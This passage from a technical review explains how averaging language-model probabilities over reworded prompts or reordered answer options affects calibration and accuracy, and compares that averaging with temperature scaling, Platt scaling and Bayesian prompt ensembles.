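| Average over seven models | UnsafeBench: NLL | ECE | HoliSafe-Bench: NLL | ECE |
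|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble mean | 0.624 | 0.109 | 0.743 | 0.163 |
| Constant guess of 0.403 | 0.666 | 0.022 | 0.685 | 0.026 |

The constant is useless for filtering because it gives every input the same score. The ensemble mean had an average AUROC of 0.73, but averaging improved the size of the probabilities more than their order. The mean had a lower NLL than the median prompt in all 14 cases, but a higher AUROC in only 9.

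The comparison somewhat favors the constant guess, because learning the base rate requires labeled data and the two benchmarks happened to have similar base rates. If only 5% of the inputs were unsafe, a constant guess of 0.403 would have an NLL of 0.54, while a guess of 0.05 would have an NLL of 0.20.

Still, if a fixed number gives a better NLL than the model's averaged probabilities, those probabilities are a poor basis for calculating expected losses. This is probably because the 15 prompts share some errors, which averaging can't remove.

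### Why the plain mean won

Theory didn't settle whether to average probabilities or log-probabilities, but this experiment gives a fairly clear answer for overconfident prompts. Weng and colleagues compared 13 ways of combining the same 15 scores without labels and ranked them by NLL in each of the 14 cases. Five of them were:

| Rule | Cases won | Average rank (1 is best) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 12 | 1.86 |
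| Mean with more weight on confident prompts | 0 | 2.36 |
| Mean without the highest and lowest score | 1 | 3.07 |
| Mean of logits | 1 | 9.79 |
| Median | 0 | 11.07 |

A logit is the logarithm of the odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). With only two options, averaging logits gives the same result as averaging log-probabilities. Six other rules, which first moved the prompts' logits towards a common average and spread, had average ranks between 5.5 and 8.9.

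To see why the mean of logits did badly, suppose ten prompts give one answer a probability of 0.99 and the other five give the opposite answer 0.95.

| Rule | Probability of the majority's answer | NLL if the majority is right | NLL if the majority is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 0.68 | 0.39 | 1.13 |
| Mean of logits | 0.89 | 0.12 | 2.20 |
| Median | 0.99 | 0.01 | 4.61 |

All three rules choose the same answer. Compared with the other two, the plain mean has slightly higher NLL when the majority is right and much lower NLL when it is wrong. In this example, the mean of logits has lower expected NLL than the plain mean only if the majority is right more than about 80% of the time. The median prompts in the experiment were right 50% to 75% of the time over all inputs, and mistakes were more common on the inputs where the prompts disagreed. Under those conditions, it helps to lower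 confidence sharply when prompts disagree, and the plain mean lowers confidence the most.

The sizes of the improvements fit this explanation. In six of the 14 cases, over 70% of the median prompt's errors had a confidence above 90%. Those six cases also had the largest reductions in NLL between the median prompt and the ensemble mean, ranging from 0.88 to 2.36. Llama-3.2-11B had one of the largest spreads, but most of its errors were less confident, and its NLL fell by only 0.26 on one benchmark and 0.39 on the other.

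The plain mean may therefore be a worse choice for a model that is already well calibrated on each prompt, or whose majority answer is nearly always right. The ranking also used only NLL, which penalizes confident errors more than the Brier score does.

### Averaging over robot instructions

Averaging over wordings has also improved calibration in models that control robots. Zollo and Zemel (2025), in *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models*, studied models that receive a camera image and an instruction, such as "Open the middle drawer of the cabinet", and output movements for a robot arm. Each movement consists of several tokens. Before the first movement, the researchers averaged the probabilities of the chosen tokens and used this average as the predicted chance that the robot would complete the task.

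GPT-4o-mini then wrote 20 rephrasings of each instruction, and the researchers averaged the 20 resulting confidence values. The robot always acted on the original instruction. Each group of tasks had 500 trials, all in simulation. The last column of this table adds s(1 − s), the Brier score of a constant forecast equal to the actual success rate s.

| Model and tasks | ECE, original instruction | ECE, 20 rephrasings | Brier score, original instruction | Brier score, 20 rephrasings | Brier score, constant |
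|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, Spatial | 0.088 | 0.053 | 0.150 | 0.145 | 0.142 |
| OpenVLA, Object | 0.060 | 0.036 | 0.108 | 0.105 | 0.106 |
| OpenVLA, Goal | 0.151 | 0.116 | 0.207 | 0.197 | 0.183 |
| NORA, Spatial | 0.099 | 0.092 | 0.105 | 0.105 | 0.095 |
| UniVLA, Spatial | 0.162 | 0.157 | 0.064 | 0.064 | 0.027 |
| MolmoAct, Spatial | 0.113 | 0.114 | 0.134 | 0.134 | 0.120 |

Averaging reduced ECE by 24% to 40% for OpenVLA and changed it by 7% or less for the other three models. NLL fell in all six rows. The gains for OpenVLA persisted when the researchers used two other prompts to generate the rephrasings.

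The constant forecast had a better Brier score than the averaged confidence in five of the six rows. No one could have made that forecast beforehand, because it uses the results of the trials. But its better score shows that the averaged confidence didn't separate failed trials from successful ones well enough to offset its remaining miscalibration.

UniVLA's main problem was underconfidence. It succeeded in 97.2% of trials, so overconfidence could account for at most 0.028 of its ECE of 0.162. Averaging barely reduced that error.

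Unlike the ensemble mean, this average uses the model's confidence in whichever movement it predicts for each rephrasing, and those movements often differ. With a rephrased instruction, OpenVLA's first movement (leaving aside the gripper) exactly matched the movement for the original instruction in only 10% to 43% of cases, depending on the tasks, although most differences were small. Averaging confidence in different movements doesn't directly lower confidence when the prompts lead to different answers, as averaging the probability of one fixed answer does.

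Calibration error generally fell as Zollo and Zemel went from one rephrasing to 5, 10 and 20, which suggests that the averaging itself helped. Unfamiliar wording may also have reduced overconfidence, since the models had probably trained on the original instructions and may be less confident with new ones. But a single rephrasing is just as unfamiliar, so unfamiliarity alone would not explain the further improvement from adding more.

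### Newer models and the choice of rewordings

Tests on current models are scarce. None of these experiments included a frontier model or a reasoning model that works through a problem at length before it answers. The largest model Voronov and colleagues used had 70 billion parameters, and the largest Weng and colleagues used had 30 billion.

The method is also harder to apply to reasoning models. Weng and colleagues read the probability of the first token, but a reasoning model's first token begins its reasoning. The probability of its final answer depends on the reasoning before it, so a proper average would need several runs for each wording.

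The benefit may not carry over, because averaging can only help if rewording changes the probabilities. *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026) tested paraphrases in 24 scenarios, and in at least 93.8% of cases they changed the probabilities by less than a margin set in advance. The order of the evidence had a larger effect. Xia and colleagues also found that most confidence estimates changed little when the prompt changed but the answer stayed the same. If newer models are less sensitive to wording, averaging will do less to correct any overconfidence.

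Even where averaging clearly helps, these experiments don't show how much of the improvement comes from using different wordings. Lowering all of one prompt's confidences by a suitable amount would also reduce overconfidence. Weng and colleagues' averaged confidences ranked inputs only slightly better than a typical prompt's did, so much of their advantage may come from simply being lower. Unlike averaging, however, lowering one prompt's confidences by a suitable amount requires labelled examples to find that amount.

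Researchers also cannot list every way of asking whether an image is unsafe, so the mean depends on which 15 templates they happened to write. Two templates may give different probabilities because of an irrelevant detail of the text or because they differ slightly in meaning. Reordering the answer options avoids both problems, since the number of possible orders is finite and the options themselves stay the same. An experimenter can also place each option in every position equally often.

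## Experiments that average over the order of the answer options

A question with four options has 24 possible orders, but four are enough to put every option under every letter once. Starting from any order and repeatedly moving the last option to the front gives four such orders, called rotations. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (Ok, Park and Lee, 2026) gives an example in which Phi-3-mini, a small open model, answers "Which type of energy does a radiator give off?"

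| Rotation | A | B | C | D | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | heat | light | solar | electrical | heat |
| 2 | electrical | heat | light | solar | electrical |
| 3 | solar | electrical | heat | light | solar |
| 4 | light | solar | electrical | heat | light |

The model chose A in all four rotations, which would have counted as correct if only the first had been tested. But the content of the options also had some effect. In the last three rotations, the model still gave "heat" probabilities of 0.44, 0.44 and 0.32, and nearly all of the rest went to the option under A. Each wrong option was under A only once, so "heat" has the highest average probability over the four rotations.

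Reordering the answer options allows a cleaner experiment than rewording the prompt, because it normally leaves the meaning unchanged. Across a full set of rotations, the correct option appears under each letter once, so an uneven answer key can't help or hurt the model. When researchers read token probabilities, running the same order twice gives essentially the same numbers, so differences between rotations come from the order.

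Four rotations still miss some order effects. For the models that Ok and colleagues ran under all 24 orders, the answer changed on an average of 47% of questions across the 24 orders, but on only 38% across the four rotations.

### How averaging cancels a letter preference

In *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023) found that most of the 20 models they tested preferred some answer letters over others. They drew 1,000 questions from MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions, with each letter correct for 250 of them. Llama-30B chose A for 34.6% of the questions and D for 15.8%, while GPT-3.5-turbo preferred C. Llama-30B's accuracy on MMLU rose from 53.1% to 68.2% when the researchers moved every correct answer to A, and fell to 41.2% when they moved every correct answer to D.

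A model might favour the letter A or whichever option comes first. To separate the two, Zheng and colleagues measured how much GPT-3.5-turbo's accuracy varied with the letter of the correct answer. The standard deviation across letters was 5.5 points with the usual prompt and 5.1 when they shuffled the letters, so that C might label the first option. It fell to 1.0 when they removed the letters and asked for the option's text. The letters were the main cause for this model, but some other models still favoured certain positions. Telling GPT-3.5-turbo that the options were in random order didn't help. In an ordinary prompt A always comes first, so rotating the options deals with both preferences.

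The cancellation is exact under a simple assumption. Suppose that a model's log score for an option is the sum of s, which depends only on the option's content, and b, which depends only on the letter. In rotation r, an option o under letter l then has the log-probability

ln p_r(o) = s(o) + b(l) − ln Z_r

where Z_r makes the probabilities in that rotation add up to 1. Over all K rotations, each option stands under each letter once, so its average log-probability is

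s(o) + (average of b over the letters) − (average of ln Z_r over the rotations)

The two averages are the same for every option, so rescaling the result to add up to 1 removes them. This leaves exactly the probabilities the model would give without any letter preference. The plain mean does not have this property, because it averages after exponentiating and dividing by a different Z_r in each rotation.

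Take two options, X and Y, and suppose the content favours X by odds of 9 to 1. If the model also favours the letter A by 9 to 1, the odds for X are 81 to 1 when X is under A, a probability of 0.988. When X is under B the preferences cancel and the probability is 0.5. The plain mean is 0.744. The mean of log-probabilities has odds of √(81 × 1) = 9 to 1, a probability of 0.9, which is what the content alone would give. Other strengths of letter preference give these results:

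| Odds favouring letter A | X under A | X under B | Plain mean | Mean of log-probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 0.900 | 0.900 | 0.900 | 0.900 |
| 3 to 1 | 0.964 | 0.750 | 0.857 | 0.900 |
| 9 to 1 | 0.988 | 0.500 | 0.744 | 0.900 |
| 99 to 1 | 0.999 | 0.083 | 0.541 | 0.900 |

The plain mean favours X in every row, but its confidence falls as the letter preference grows, even though the evidence about X stays the same. If 0.9 is the right confidence, the plain mean is underconfident. But if the model is also overconfident about content, 0.9 is too high, and the plain mean may be closer to the right confidence by accident. The mean of log-probabilities removes the letter preference but not any overconfidence about content.

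### Estimating the preference with PriDe

If a model has much the same letter preference on every question, there is no need to run every question K times. Zheng and colleagues proposed PriDe (debiasing with prior estimation), which measures the preference on a few questions and removes it from the rest:

1. Run a small share of the questions, such as 5%, under all K rotations.
2. For each of these questions, average the log-probability of each letter over the rotations. Every letter has now shown every option once, so the options' own scores contribute equally to all letters, and the remaining differences are the letter preference.
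3. Turn these averages into probabilities that add up to 1, and average them over the questions. The result is the estimated preference for each letter.
4. Run every other question once, divide each letter's probability by the estimate for that letter, and rescale.

In the two-option example with letter odds of 9 to 1, the estimated preference is 0.9 for A and 0.1 for B. With X under A, the corrected scores are 0.988 / 0.9 = 1.10 for X and 0.012 / 0.1 = 0.12 for Y. Those are odds of 9 to 1, so one order is enough to recover the probability of 0.9. For four-option questions, estimating the preference on 5% of them requires an average of 1.15 forward passes per question.

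PriDe needs no labelled answers, but it does need the model's probabilities for the option letters. *GYROval* (2026), a paper on measuring cultural values in language models, notes that commercial services rarely provide these, so reordering the options is the practical remedy for those services. Zheng and colleagues had to estimate the probabilities for GPT-3.5-turbo from 100 sampled answers.

Zheng and colleagues estimated similar preferences whether they used 2% or 20% of the questions. An estimate from one subject also worked on others, though accuracy fell slightly when the subjects were very different. PriDe mostly changed answers in which the model had little confidence, often to the option it had ranked second. Taking the plain mean over rotations also changed confident answers. It made the probabilities much flatter, as expected from the two-option table. PriDe should reduce overconfidence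 less than the plain mean does, since it corrects only the part that comes from the option letters.

### Flips and skew

Counting how often a model chooses each letter can miss order effects. *Teacher-Student Training for Debiasing* (2024) notes that a model whose answers never depend on order can't favour a position overall, but that the reverse doesn't hold. A model might lean towards A on half of the questions and towards D on the other half, and these leanings would partly cancel out in the totals.

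Ok and colleagues found an exact relation between the two kinds of order effect. Their flip rate is the share of questions for which the chosen option changes anywhere among the K rotations. Their positional skew describes only those questions, and is the standard deviation of the shares of answers that fall on each letter. For the answers to all questions together,

standard deviation of the letter shares = flip rate × positional skew

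The proof starts with the questions where the model always chooses the same option. That option appears under each letter once, so these questions add equally to every letter's share. With flip rate F, a letter's share of all answers is therefore (1 − F)/K + F × g, where g is its share among the questions that flip. Subtracting the even share 1/K leaves F × (g − 1/K). Each letter's deviation from an even split is F times its deviation among the flipping questions, so the standard deviation is also F times the standard deviation among those questions.

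Two invented models with four-option questions show why the distinction matters:

| | Flip rate | Letter shares among flipping questions (A, B, C, D) | Positional skew | Letter shares overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 40% | 40%, 20%, 20%, 20% | 0.087 | 31%, 23%, 23%, 23% |
| Model 2 | 10% | 85%, 5%, 5%, 5% | 0.346 | 31%, 23%, 23%, 23% |

The overall letter shares are identical, with a standard deviation of 0.035, but reordering the options changes the first model's answer on four times as many questions.

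Ok and colleagues measured both quantities for 41 versions of open models on up to 12 benchmarks each. More accurate models flipped much less often, with a rank correlation of −0.95 between accuracy and flip rate. The correlation is partly arithmetic, because a model that flips on a question must answer it wrongly at least once. A model with 95% accuracy on four-option questions can't flip on more than 20% of them. Among four-option results with accuracy too low for this limit to matter, the correlation was still −0.88.

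Flips were most common where the model's top two options had similar probabilities. The gap between these probabilities, measured in a single option order, distinguished questions that flipped from those that didn't with a median AUROC of 0.85. This fits the conjecture in *Large Language Models Sensitivity to The Order of Options in Multiple-Choice Questions* (Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2023) that order matters most when a model is uncertain between its leading choices.

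The skew was related to the letter preference instead. Dividing by PriDe's estimates reduced the skew by about 36%, but dividing by the same estimates shuffled among the letters increased it by about 34%. The flip rate changed little either way.

### Removing the preference or combining orders

Ok and colleagues then compared PriDe with a method that multiplies each option's probability in one order by its probability in the reversed order and chooses the option with the largest product. The table covers benchmarks with at least three options. The changes in flip rate and skew are geometric means over model-benchmark pairs. The accuracy range is the difference between the best and worst accuracy when every correct answer has the same letter.

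| Method | Flip rate | Skew | Accuracy range | Accuracy | Same wrong answer in every rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | – | – | 16.7 points | – | – |
| PriDe | no change | −32% | 9.6 points | +0.5 points | +0.3 points |
| Order × reversal | −42% | −24% | 8.2 points | +2.8 points | +6.2 points |
| PriDe, then order × reversal | −42% | −37% | 5.3 points | +2.9 points | +6.6 points |

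PriDe and the reversal method did about equally well on the accuracy range, but PriDe mainly lowered the skew, while the reversal method mainly lowered the flip rate. PriDe stopped 3.5% of questions from flipping and made another 2.7% start. If the letter preference were the same on every question and nothing else about order mattered, removing it would have stopped all the flips. Ok and colleagues didn't determine how many of the remaining flips come from errors in estimating the preference and how many from preferences that differ between questions.

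The reversal method can't cancel every letter preference. Reversing four options swaps A with D and B with C, so each option receives the average preference for the two letters it appears under. Preferences of 3, 1, −1 and −3 for A to D cancel within each pair. A preference for A alone, such as 3, −1, −1 and −1, becomes 1, −1, −1 and 1, which favours the outer letters. On four-option questions, about half of the models' letter preference (measured by its standard deviation) remained on average after reversal. Averaging log-probabilities over all four rotations would cancel any fixed preference but takes twice as many passes.

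The last column shows that a stable answer isn't necessarily correct, whatever it may reveal about the model's beliefs. The reversal method stopped the answers to 15.9% of questions from flipping, but about two in five of these questions settled on a wrong answer. In nine out of ten such cases, that answer was the one the model had already chosen most often across the orders. So the method mostly turned an existing majority into a fixed answer. Accuracy could still rise because most of the newly stable answers were correct.

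How much averaging improves accuracy depends on whether the model's errors change with the order of the options. In *Maya a1* (2026), a confidence-weighted vote over about four orders per question raised a model's accuracy only from 69.1% to 69.7%, because most of its errors were the same in every order.

### The effect on calibration

In *Bits or permutations?*, Khan, Logesh and Misri (2026) measured calibration directly. They tested Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters on 300 questions from each of four benchmarks. The questions tested school science, exam subjects and the ability to choose the most plausible continuation of a text. They presented each question's answer options in eight orders: the four rotations of the original order and the four rotations of its reverse. They then rescaled the probabilities of the four answer letters to add up to 1. Before rescaling, the letters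 had 79% of the total probability in the smaller model and 73% in the larger one.

Both models favored one letter. The smaller model chose D 40% of the time, and the larger chose A 29%. Averaging the probabilities over four rotations of the answer options raised accuracy by 5.3 points for the smaller model and 3.8 for the larger. Averaging over just two orders raised it by 3.5 and 3.2 points, respectively.

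The next table compares using a single order with taking the plain mean over four orders. The last row shows the smaller model with its weights rounded to 4 bits each, which saves memory but damages the model.

| Model | Confidence, one order | Accuracy, one order | ECE, one order | Confidence, four orders | Accuracy, four orders | ECE, four orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.676 | 0.494 | 0.182 | 0.579 | 0.547 | 0.032 |
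| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.914 | 0.674 | 0.240 | 0.797 | 0.713 | 0.084 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, 4-bit | 0.683 | 0.351 | 0.332 | 0.391 | 0.477 | 0.087 |

Averaging lowered ECE from 0.182 to 0.032 for one of the two undamaged models and from 0.240 to 0.084 for the other. It did so because both models started out very overconfident, and it doesn't always lower ECE in other cases.

In the first two rows, ECE equals the difference between average confidence and accuracy, both before and after averaging. That happens only if the errors in all the bins go in the same direction, so both models were overconfident at essentially every level of confidence before averaging and were still slightly overconfident afterward. The fall in ECE can therefore be split between lower confidence and higher accuracy. Lower confidence accounts for about two thirds of the fall for the smaller model and three quarters for the larger one.

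The experiments on rewording left open whether averaging does more than lower confidence. Averaging over orders clearly did more, because it raised accuracy. Scaling down one order's confidence can't do that, since the same option still ranks first. Averaging also made confidence slightly better at separating right answers from wrong ones, raising its AUROC from 0.687 to 0.721 for the smaller model and from 0.777 to 0.796 for the larger one. Agreement between the orders predicted correctness about as well as the averaged confidence did. Still, most of the fall in ECE came from lower confidence, which a correction fitted on labelled examples might have achieved with a single order.

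Averaging can make a model underconfident when its letter preference is very strong. The 4-bit model chose A in 78% of cases. When asked which items would be most useful at home during a power failure, it chose A in all four rotations. The mean over the rotations correctly favoured "flashlights and extra batteries", but only by 0.38 to 0.24. Over all questions, the averaged probabilities had a mean confidence of 0.391 and an accuracy of 0.477, whereas the model had been severely overconfident before averaging. Its ECE after averaging is almost the same as that of Qwen3-1.7B, which is overconfident.

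This is the flattening from the two-option example. Averaging log-probabilities might have avoided it, but Khan and colleagues studied calibration only for the plain mean. For the two models that weren't harmed, it would probably have left them more overconfident, because averaging log-probabilities usually flattens less.

The plain mean, the mean of log-probabilities and a majority vote had similar accuracy. Khan and colleagues also checked how often averaging over the four original rotations gave a different answer from averaging over the four reversed ones. The mean of log-probabilities gave the fewest disagreements in all eight settings where the model still performed well above chance. It would have given none if order affected the answers only through a fixed letter preference. But it gave disagreements on 27% of questions for the 4-bit model, so the order of the options must matter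 in other ways too.

### Larger and commercial models

Khan and colleagues used very small models, and stronger models usually change their answers less. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,037 questions from the American law school admission test. Shuffling the options changed the result on 0.5% to 6.2% of questions for frontier models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, and on 25% to 30% for small models. Changes from right to wrong were about as common as changes from wrong to right.

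Some of these changes may have nothing to do with order, because commercial models can give different answers to the same prompt. Ok and colleagues checked this with three OpenAI models on 535 questions from MMLU. They asked for a one-letter reply under four rotations of the answer options and ran the first rotation twice.

| Model | Answer changed on repeating the same order | Answer changed in another order |
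|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1.7% | 1.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 6.2% | 6.7% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 16.8% | 21.0% |

GPT-6 Luna was the only model for which reordering the options changed clearly more answers than repeating the question in the same order. For the other two models, averaging sampled answers over several orders may do little more than averaging repeated answers to one order.

Studies of sampled answers therefore need to separate the effect of order from random variation. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) does this for reasoning models that state their confidence, using four rotations of the answer options with five samples of each. Even if order had no effect, the average confidence of the rotations would differ by chance, with an expected variance of one fifth of the variance within a rotation. Subtracting that amount from the observed variance between the averages gives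 an estimate of the variance due to order.

High accuracy also makes a letter preference hard to detect. *Position Bias is Hidden Behind Ceiling Effects* (Tamba, 2026) tested every answer order on GPT-4o mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 3, using five MMLU subjects and 24,000 model calls. A preference for particular positions was statistically detectable only where accuracy was roughly between 60% and 95%. Tamba concludes that the absence of a signal above this range means "not measurable, not unbiased". The mathematical identity from Ok and colleagues helps explain this absence. At 97% accuracy, at most 12% of four-option questions can flip when the options are reordered, so even a strong preference can change few answers.

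Questions without an agreed answer avoid this ceiling, and some strong models show a position preference on them. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) randomised the order of the options separately for each run. On the two-option questions about arms control, the GPT model chose the second option 61.8% of the time, Claude 54.7% and Gemini 49.9%. In another two-option part of the benchmark, all three were close to 50%. Such questions can't test calibration, but they can reveal a position preference that doesn't show up on easy exam questions.

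Reordering also helps most when a model strongly prefers certain positions. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) tested models that grade texts on a five-point scale, with the possible scores listed as options. It compared ten gradings over balanced orders with ten gradings in one fixed order. The scores from balanced orders agreed detectably better with human scores in 8 of 12 comparisons and detectably worse in none. The gains came from the models with the strongest position preferences.

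None of these tests of larger models measured the ECE of probabilities averaged over answer orders, so they don't show whether the improvement Khan and colleagues found would also occur in larger models.

### Options that reordering breaks

The assumption that reordering preserves meaning is wrong for options that refer to other options. "All of the above" makes sense only at the end of the list, and three of the four rotations put it somewhere else. "Both A and C" refers to a different pair of options in two of the four rotations. Averaging over such orders mixes answers to the original question with answers to different or meaningless ones.

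Keeping "all of the above" under D and rotating the other three options through A, B and C only partly cancels the model's preferences for particular letters. In the average log-probabilities, the three rotated options each receive the average preference for A, B and C, while "all of the above" always receives the preference for D. If the model favours D, its confidence in "all of the above" will still be too high. A PriDe estimate from ordinary questions could correct this, because it gives the preference for D separately. Rewriting the option as "all of the other options" is simpler, because that wording keeps its meaning in any position.

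An option's position can affect a model's answer even when the option's meaning stays the same. *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) used questions about social bias with three options, one of which was "unknown". The model chose "unknown" 92.6% of the time when it came first and about 95% of the time in the other two positions. These averages differ little, but the model switched between "unknown" and a definite answer on 7.8% of the questions when the options moved.

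Reordering the options also doesn't remove any clues in their wording. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) gave three models the options of 400 legal questions without the questions. Placing the correct option in each of the four positions in turn changed the models' measured ability to find it by no more than 0.022. A model can therefore choose the correct option in every order, with high average confidence, because that option reads like a correct answer.

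## Comparisons with recalibration on labelled examples

Averaging over prompts needs no labelled answers. When some are available, one can instead fit a correction to a single prompt's confidence, which avoids the extra forward passes. In the most thorough comparison, a corrected single prompt did better than a corrected average on inputs like those used to fit the correction, but worse on a different benchmark. Both differences were small, and fitting a correction mattered more than the choice between a single prompt and an average.

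### Three ways to correct a confidence score

Temperature scaling raises each option's probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to add up to 1. The temperature τ is usually the value that gives the lowest NLL on the labelled examples. With two options, a temperature of 2 takes the square root of the odds, so a probability of 0.95 (19 to 1) becomes 0.81 (about 4.4 to 1). A probability of 0.5 stays at 0.5, so temperature scaling can't correct a model that chooses "safe" too often.

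Platt scaling adds a second fitted number, which can correct such a bias:

new log-odds = a × old log-odds + b

With a = 0.5 and b = −0.7, a probability of 0.95 becomes 0.68, and 0.5 becomes 0.33.

Isotonic regression corrects confidences with a step function that never decreases as the original confidence rises. Suppose four equal-sized groups of answers have confidences of 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, and the fractions of correct answers are 0.5, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.8. The middle two fractions are out of order, so the method averages them, and the corrected confidences are 0.5, 0.65, 0.65 and 0.8. Isotonic regression can fit almost any pattern of miscalibration, but with few labels it also fits noise.

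All three methods work on a single prompt or on an ensemble mean. For yes-or-no questions, they keep inputs in the same order, apart from ties, as long as a is positive. If one prompt gives two images the same probability of being unsafe, their corrected probabilities will also be equal. Averaging can separate the two images if the other prompts agree with the first on only one of them. It therefore adds information that correcting a single prompt cannot, but we need experiments to measure how useful that information is.

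### Averaging and temperature scaling together

Hua, Svegliato and colleagues, in *Calibrating Black Box LLMs with Prompt Variations*, ran an early comparison on text-davinci-003, a long-outdated OpenAI model. They took 100 questions from each of nine sets and had the model reword each question. For example, it changed "A frameshift mutation is created when" to "The creation of frameshift mutation occurs when". They averaged the probabilities over the rewordings and, in one condition, applied temperature scaling to the average.

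| Treatment | ECE | Brier score | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.141 | 0.32 | 0.64 |
| Averaging | 0.116 | 0.27 | 0.62 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.090 | 0.22 | 0.64 |
| Both | 0.039 | 0.21 | 0.62 |

Temperature scaling alone did better than averaging alone on every measure. Combining the two gave a much better ECE than either alone, but improved the Brier score by only 0.01 over temperature scaling alone. Averaging also lowered accuracy by two points overall and by seven points on the nutrition questions.

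The ECE of 0.039 is somewhat optimistic because it was calculated on all 900 questions pooled together, which reduces sampling noise and lets overconfidence on one set offset underconfidence on another. The nine separate ECEs average 0.057 for the combination and 0.089 for temperature scaling alone. On the marketing questions, where the untreated model was already well calibrated, averaging raised ECE from 0.037 to 0.047, and the combination only brought it back to 0.037.

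Hua and colleagues don't say which questions they used to fit the temperature. If they used the test questions, both results with temperature scaling are too optimistic. According to Weng and colleagues, the earlier work on CAPE also found that single prompts with a temperature tuned for each dataset could have a lower ECE than an untuned ensemble.

### Learning how much weight each prompt deserves

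Labels can also show which prompts to trust. Tonolini, Massiah and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Prompt Ensembles*, proposed a method called BayesPE, which replaces the plain mean with a weighted one. It treats the choice of prompt as a hidden variable, as if one of the prompts were the right one to use and the labelled examples were evidence about which:

1. Start with N prompts that mean the same thing, and consider them equally good.
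2. Run every prompt on M labelled examples. For prompt i, add up the logarithms of the probabilities it gives to the correct labels, and call the sum Lᵢ.
3. Find weights w₁ to w_N that add up to 1 and maximise Σ wᵢLᵢ − Σ wᵢ ln wᵢ.
4. For a new input, run all the prompts and average their probabilities with these weights.

The first term in step 3 is larger when prompts that fit the labelled examples get more weight. The second is the entropy of the weights, which is highest when all the weights are equal. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best weights, which are the same as those from Bayes' rule with equal starting probabilities. Each is proportional to e^Lᵢ, the product of the probabilities that the model assigned to the correct labels when using prompt i.

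For three prompts with an average NLL of 0.50, 0.52 and 0.60 on the labelled examples, the weights are:

| Labelled examples | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 0.46 | 0.37 | 0.17 |
| 50 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.005 |
| 500 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

BayesPE is the plain ensemble mean when it has no labelled examples, and as their number grows without limit, it puts all its weight on the prompt with the lowest NLL.

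The second limit is a weakness because the objective scores each prompt separately, so it does not account for errors that offset each other across prompts. Weng and colleagues used 15 safety prompts and a training set of 8,109 labelled images. With that many images, a difference of only 0.01 in NLL would lead BayesPE to give one prompt practically all the weight. But the plain mean nearly always beat the best single prompt in their tests, so BayesPE would probably have done worse than equal weights.

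With very few labels, a single example can also distort the prompt weights. If a prompt gives that example's correct label a probability of 0.01, its weight falls by a factor of 100 relative to a prompt that gives the label a probability near 1. Tonolini and colleagues found that weights fitted on five Amazon reviews gave worse NLL than equal weights. With tens of examples, the fitted weights matched or beat equal ones.

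BayesPE also assumes that the prompts mean the same thing. If they do, an ideal model would give the same probabilities under all of them, so any differences between prompts must be errors. Tonolini and colleagues use this to prove that the average divergence of the prompts' probabilities from their weighted mean is a lower bound on the model's expected avoidable error. The bound holds because no distribution, including the ideal model's, is closer to the prompts' probabilities on average than their weighted mean. But the bound is zero if all the prompts give the same wrong probabilities, and if the prompts differ in meaning, some of their disagreement isn't error. Tonolini and colleagues concede that equivalence is hard to define, since their own definition refers to a model with no avoidable error. They used unedited rewordings from GPT-3.5-turbo as prompts.

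### What the learned weights achieved

Tonolini and colleagues tested BayesPE on ten text-classification tasks, such as detecting spam and sorting questions by topic. They ran each task on five open models with 7 to 40 billion parameters, with and without solved examples in the prompt, for a total of 100 experiments. Each experiment used five prompts, 50 labelled examples for fitting and 200 test examples, and they repeated each one ten times with new draws. The next table compares three methods with a single prompt chosen at random.

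| Method | Average change in ECE | Average change in AUROC | Experiments with the best NLL, or no clear difference from the best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | −20% | −4% | 37 |
| Best single prompt | −26% | +16% | 55 |
| Learned weights | −32% | +24% | 96 |

Weighting the prompts equally lowered ECE but slightly worsened the ranking, probably because some of the five prompts were poor and a plain mean includes them all. Using 50 labels to choose a single prompt did better on both measures, with a fifth of the forward passes.

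Learned weights did better than the best single prompt, perhaps partly because of how the researchers chose that prompt. They took the one with the highest accuracy on the 50 examples, whereas BayesPE uses the probabilities. Accuracy on 50 examples changes in steps of two percentage points and doesn't penalise overconfidence, so it is only a rough guide to which prompt gives the best probabilities.

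The BayesPE experiments did not include a comparison with temperature scaling, Platt scaling or isotonic regression, any of which could have used the same 50 labels. Weights can only select or mix the prompts' probabilities, so they can't correct an error that every prompt shares. On film reviews, for example, learned weights reduced the NLL of the 30-billion-parameter model MPT from 2.11 to 1.20. That is still far worse than the 0.69 from answering 50% every time, and the ECE was 0.26. The experiments therefore show that learned weights beat equal ones, but not that weighting is the best use of 50 labels.

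### Weights that depend on the image

The best prompt may differ from one input to another. For example, a prompt that mentions lighting may be more useful for judging photographs than abstract art. *Calibrating MLLM-as-a-judge via Multimodal Bayesian Prompt Ensembles* extends BayesPE to such cases. GPT-4o acts as the judge, predicting which of two computer-generated images people prefer.

The method sorts unlabelled images into groups by visual similarity and learns a separate set of prompt weights for each group. A new image can belong partly to several groups, in which case its prompt weights are a mixture of those groups' weights. This is equivalent to running BayesPE separately in each group when each image belongs to exactly one group, and the grouping has no effect when every image belongs equally to all groups.

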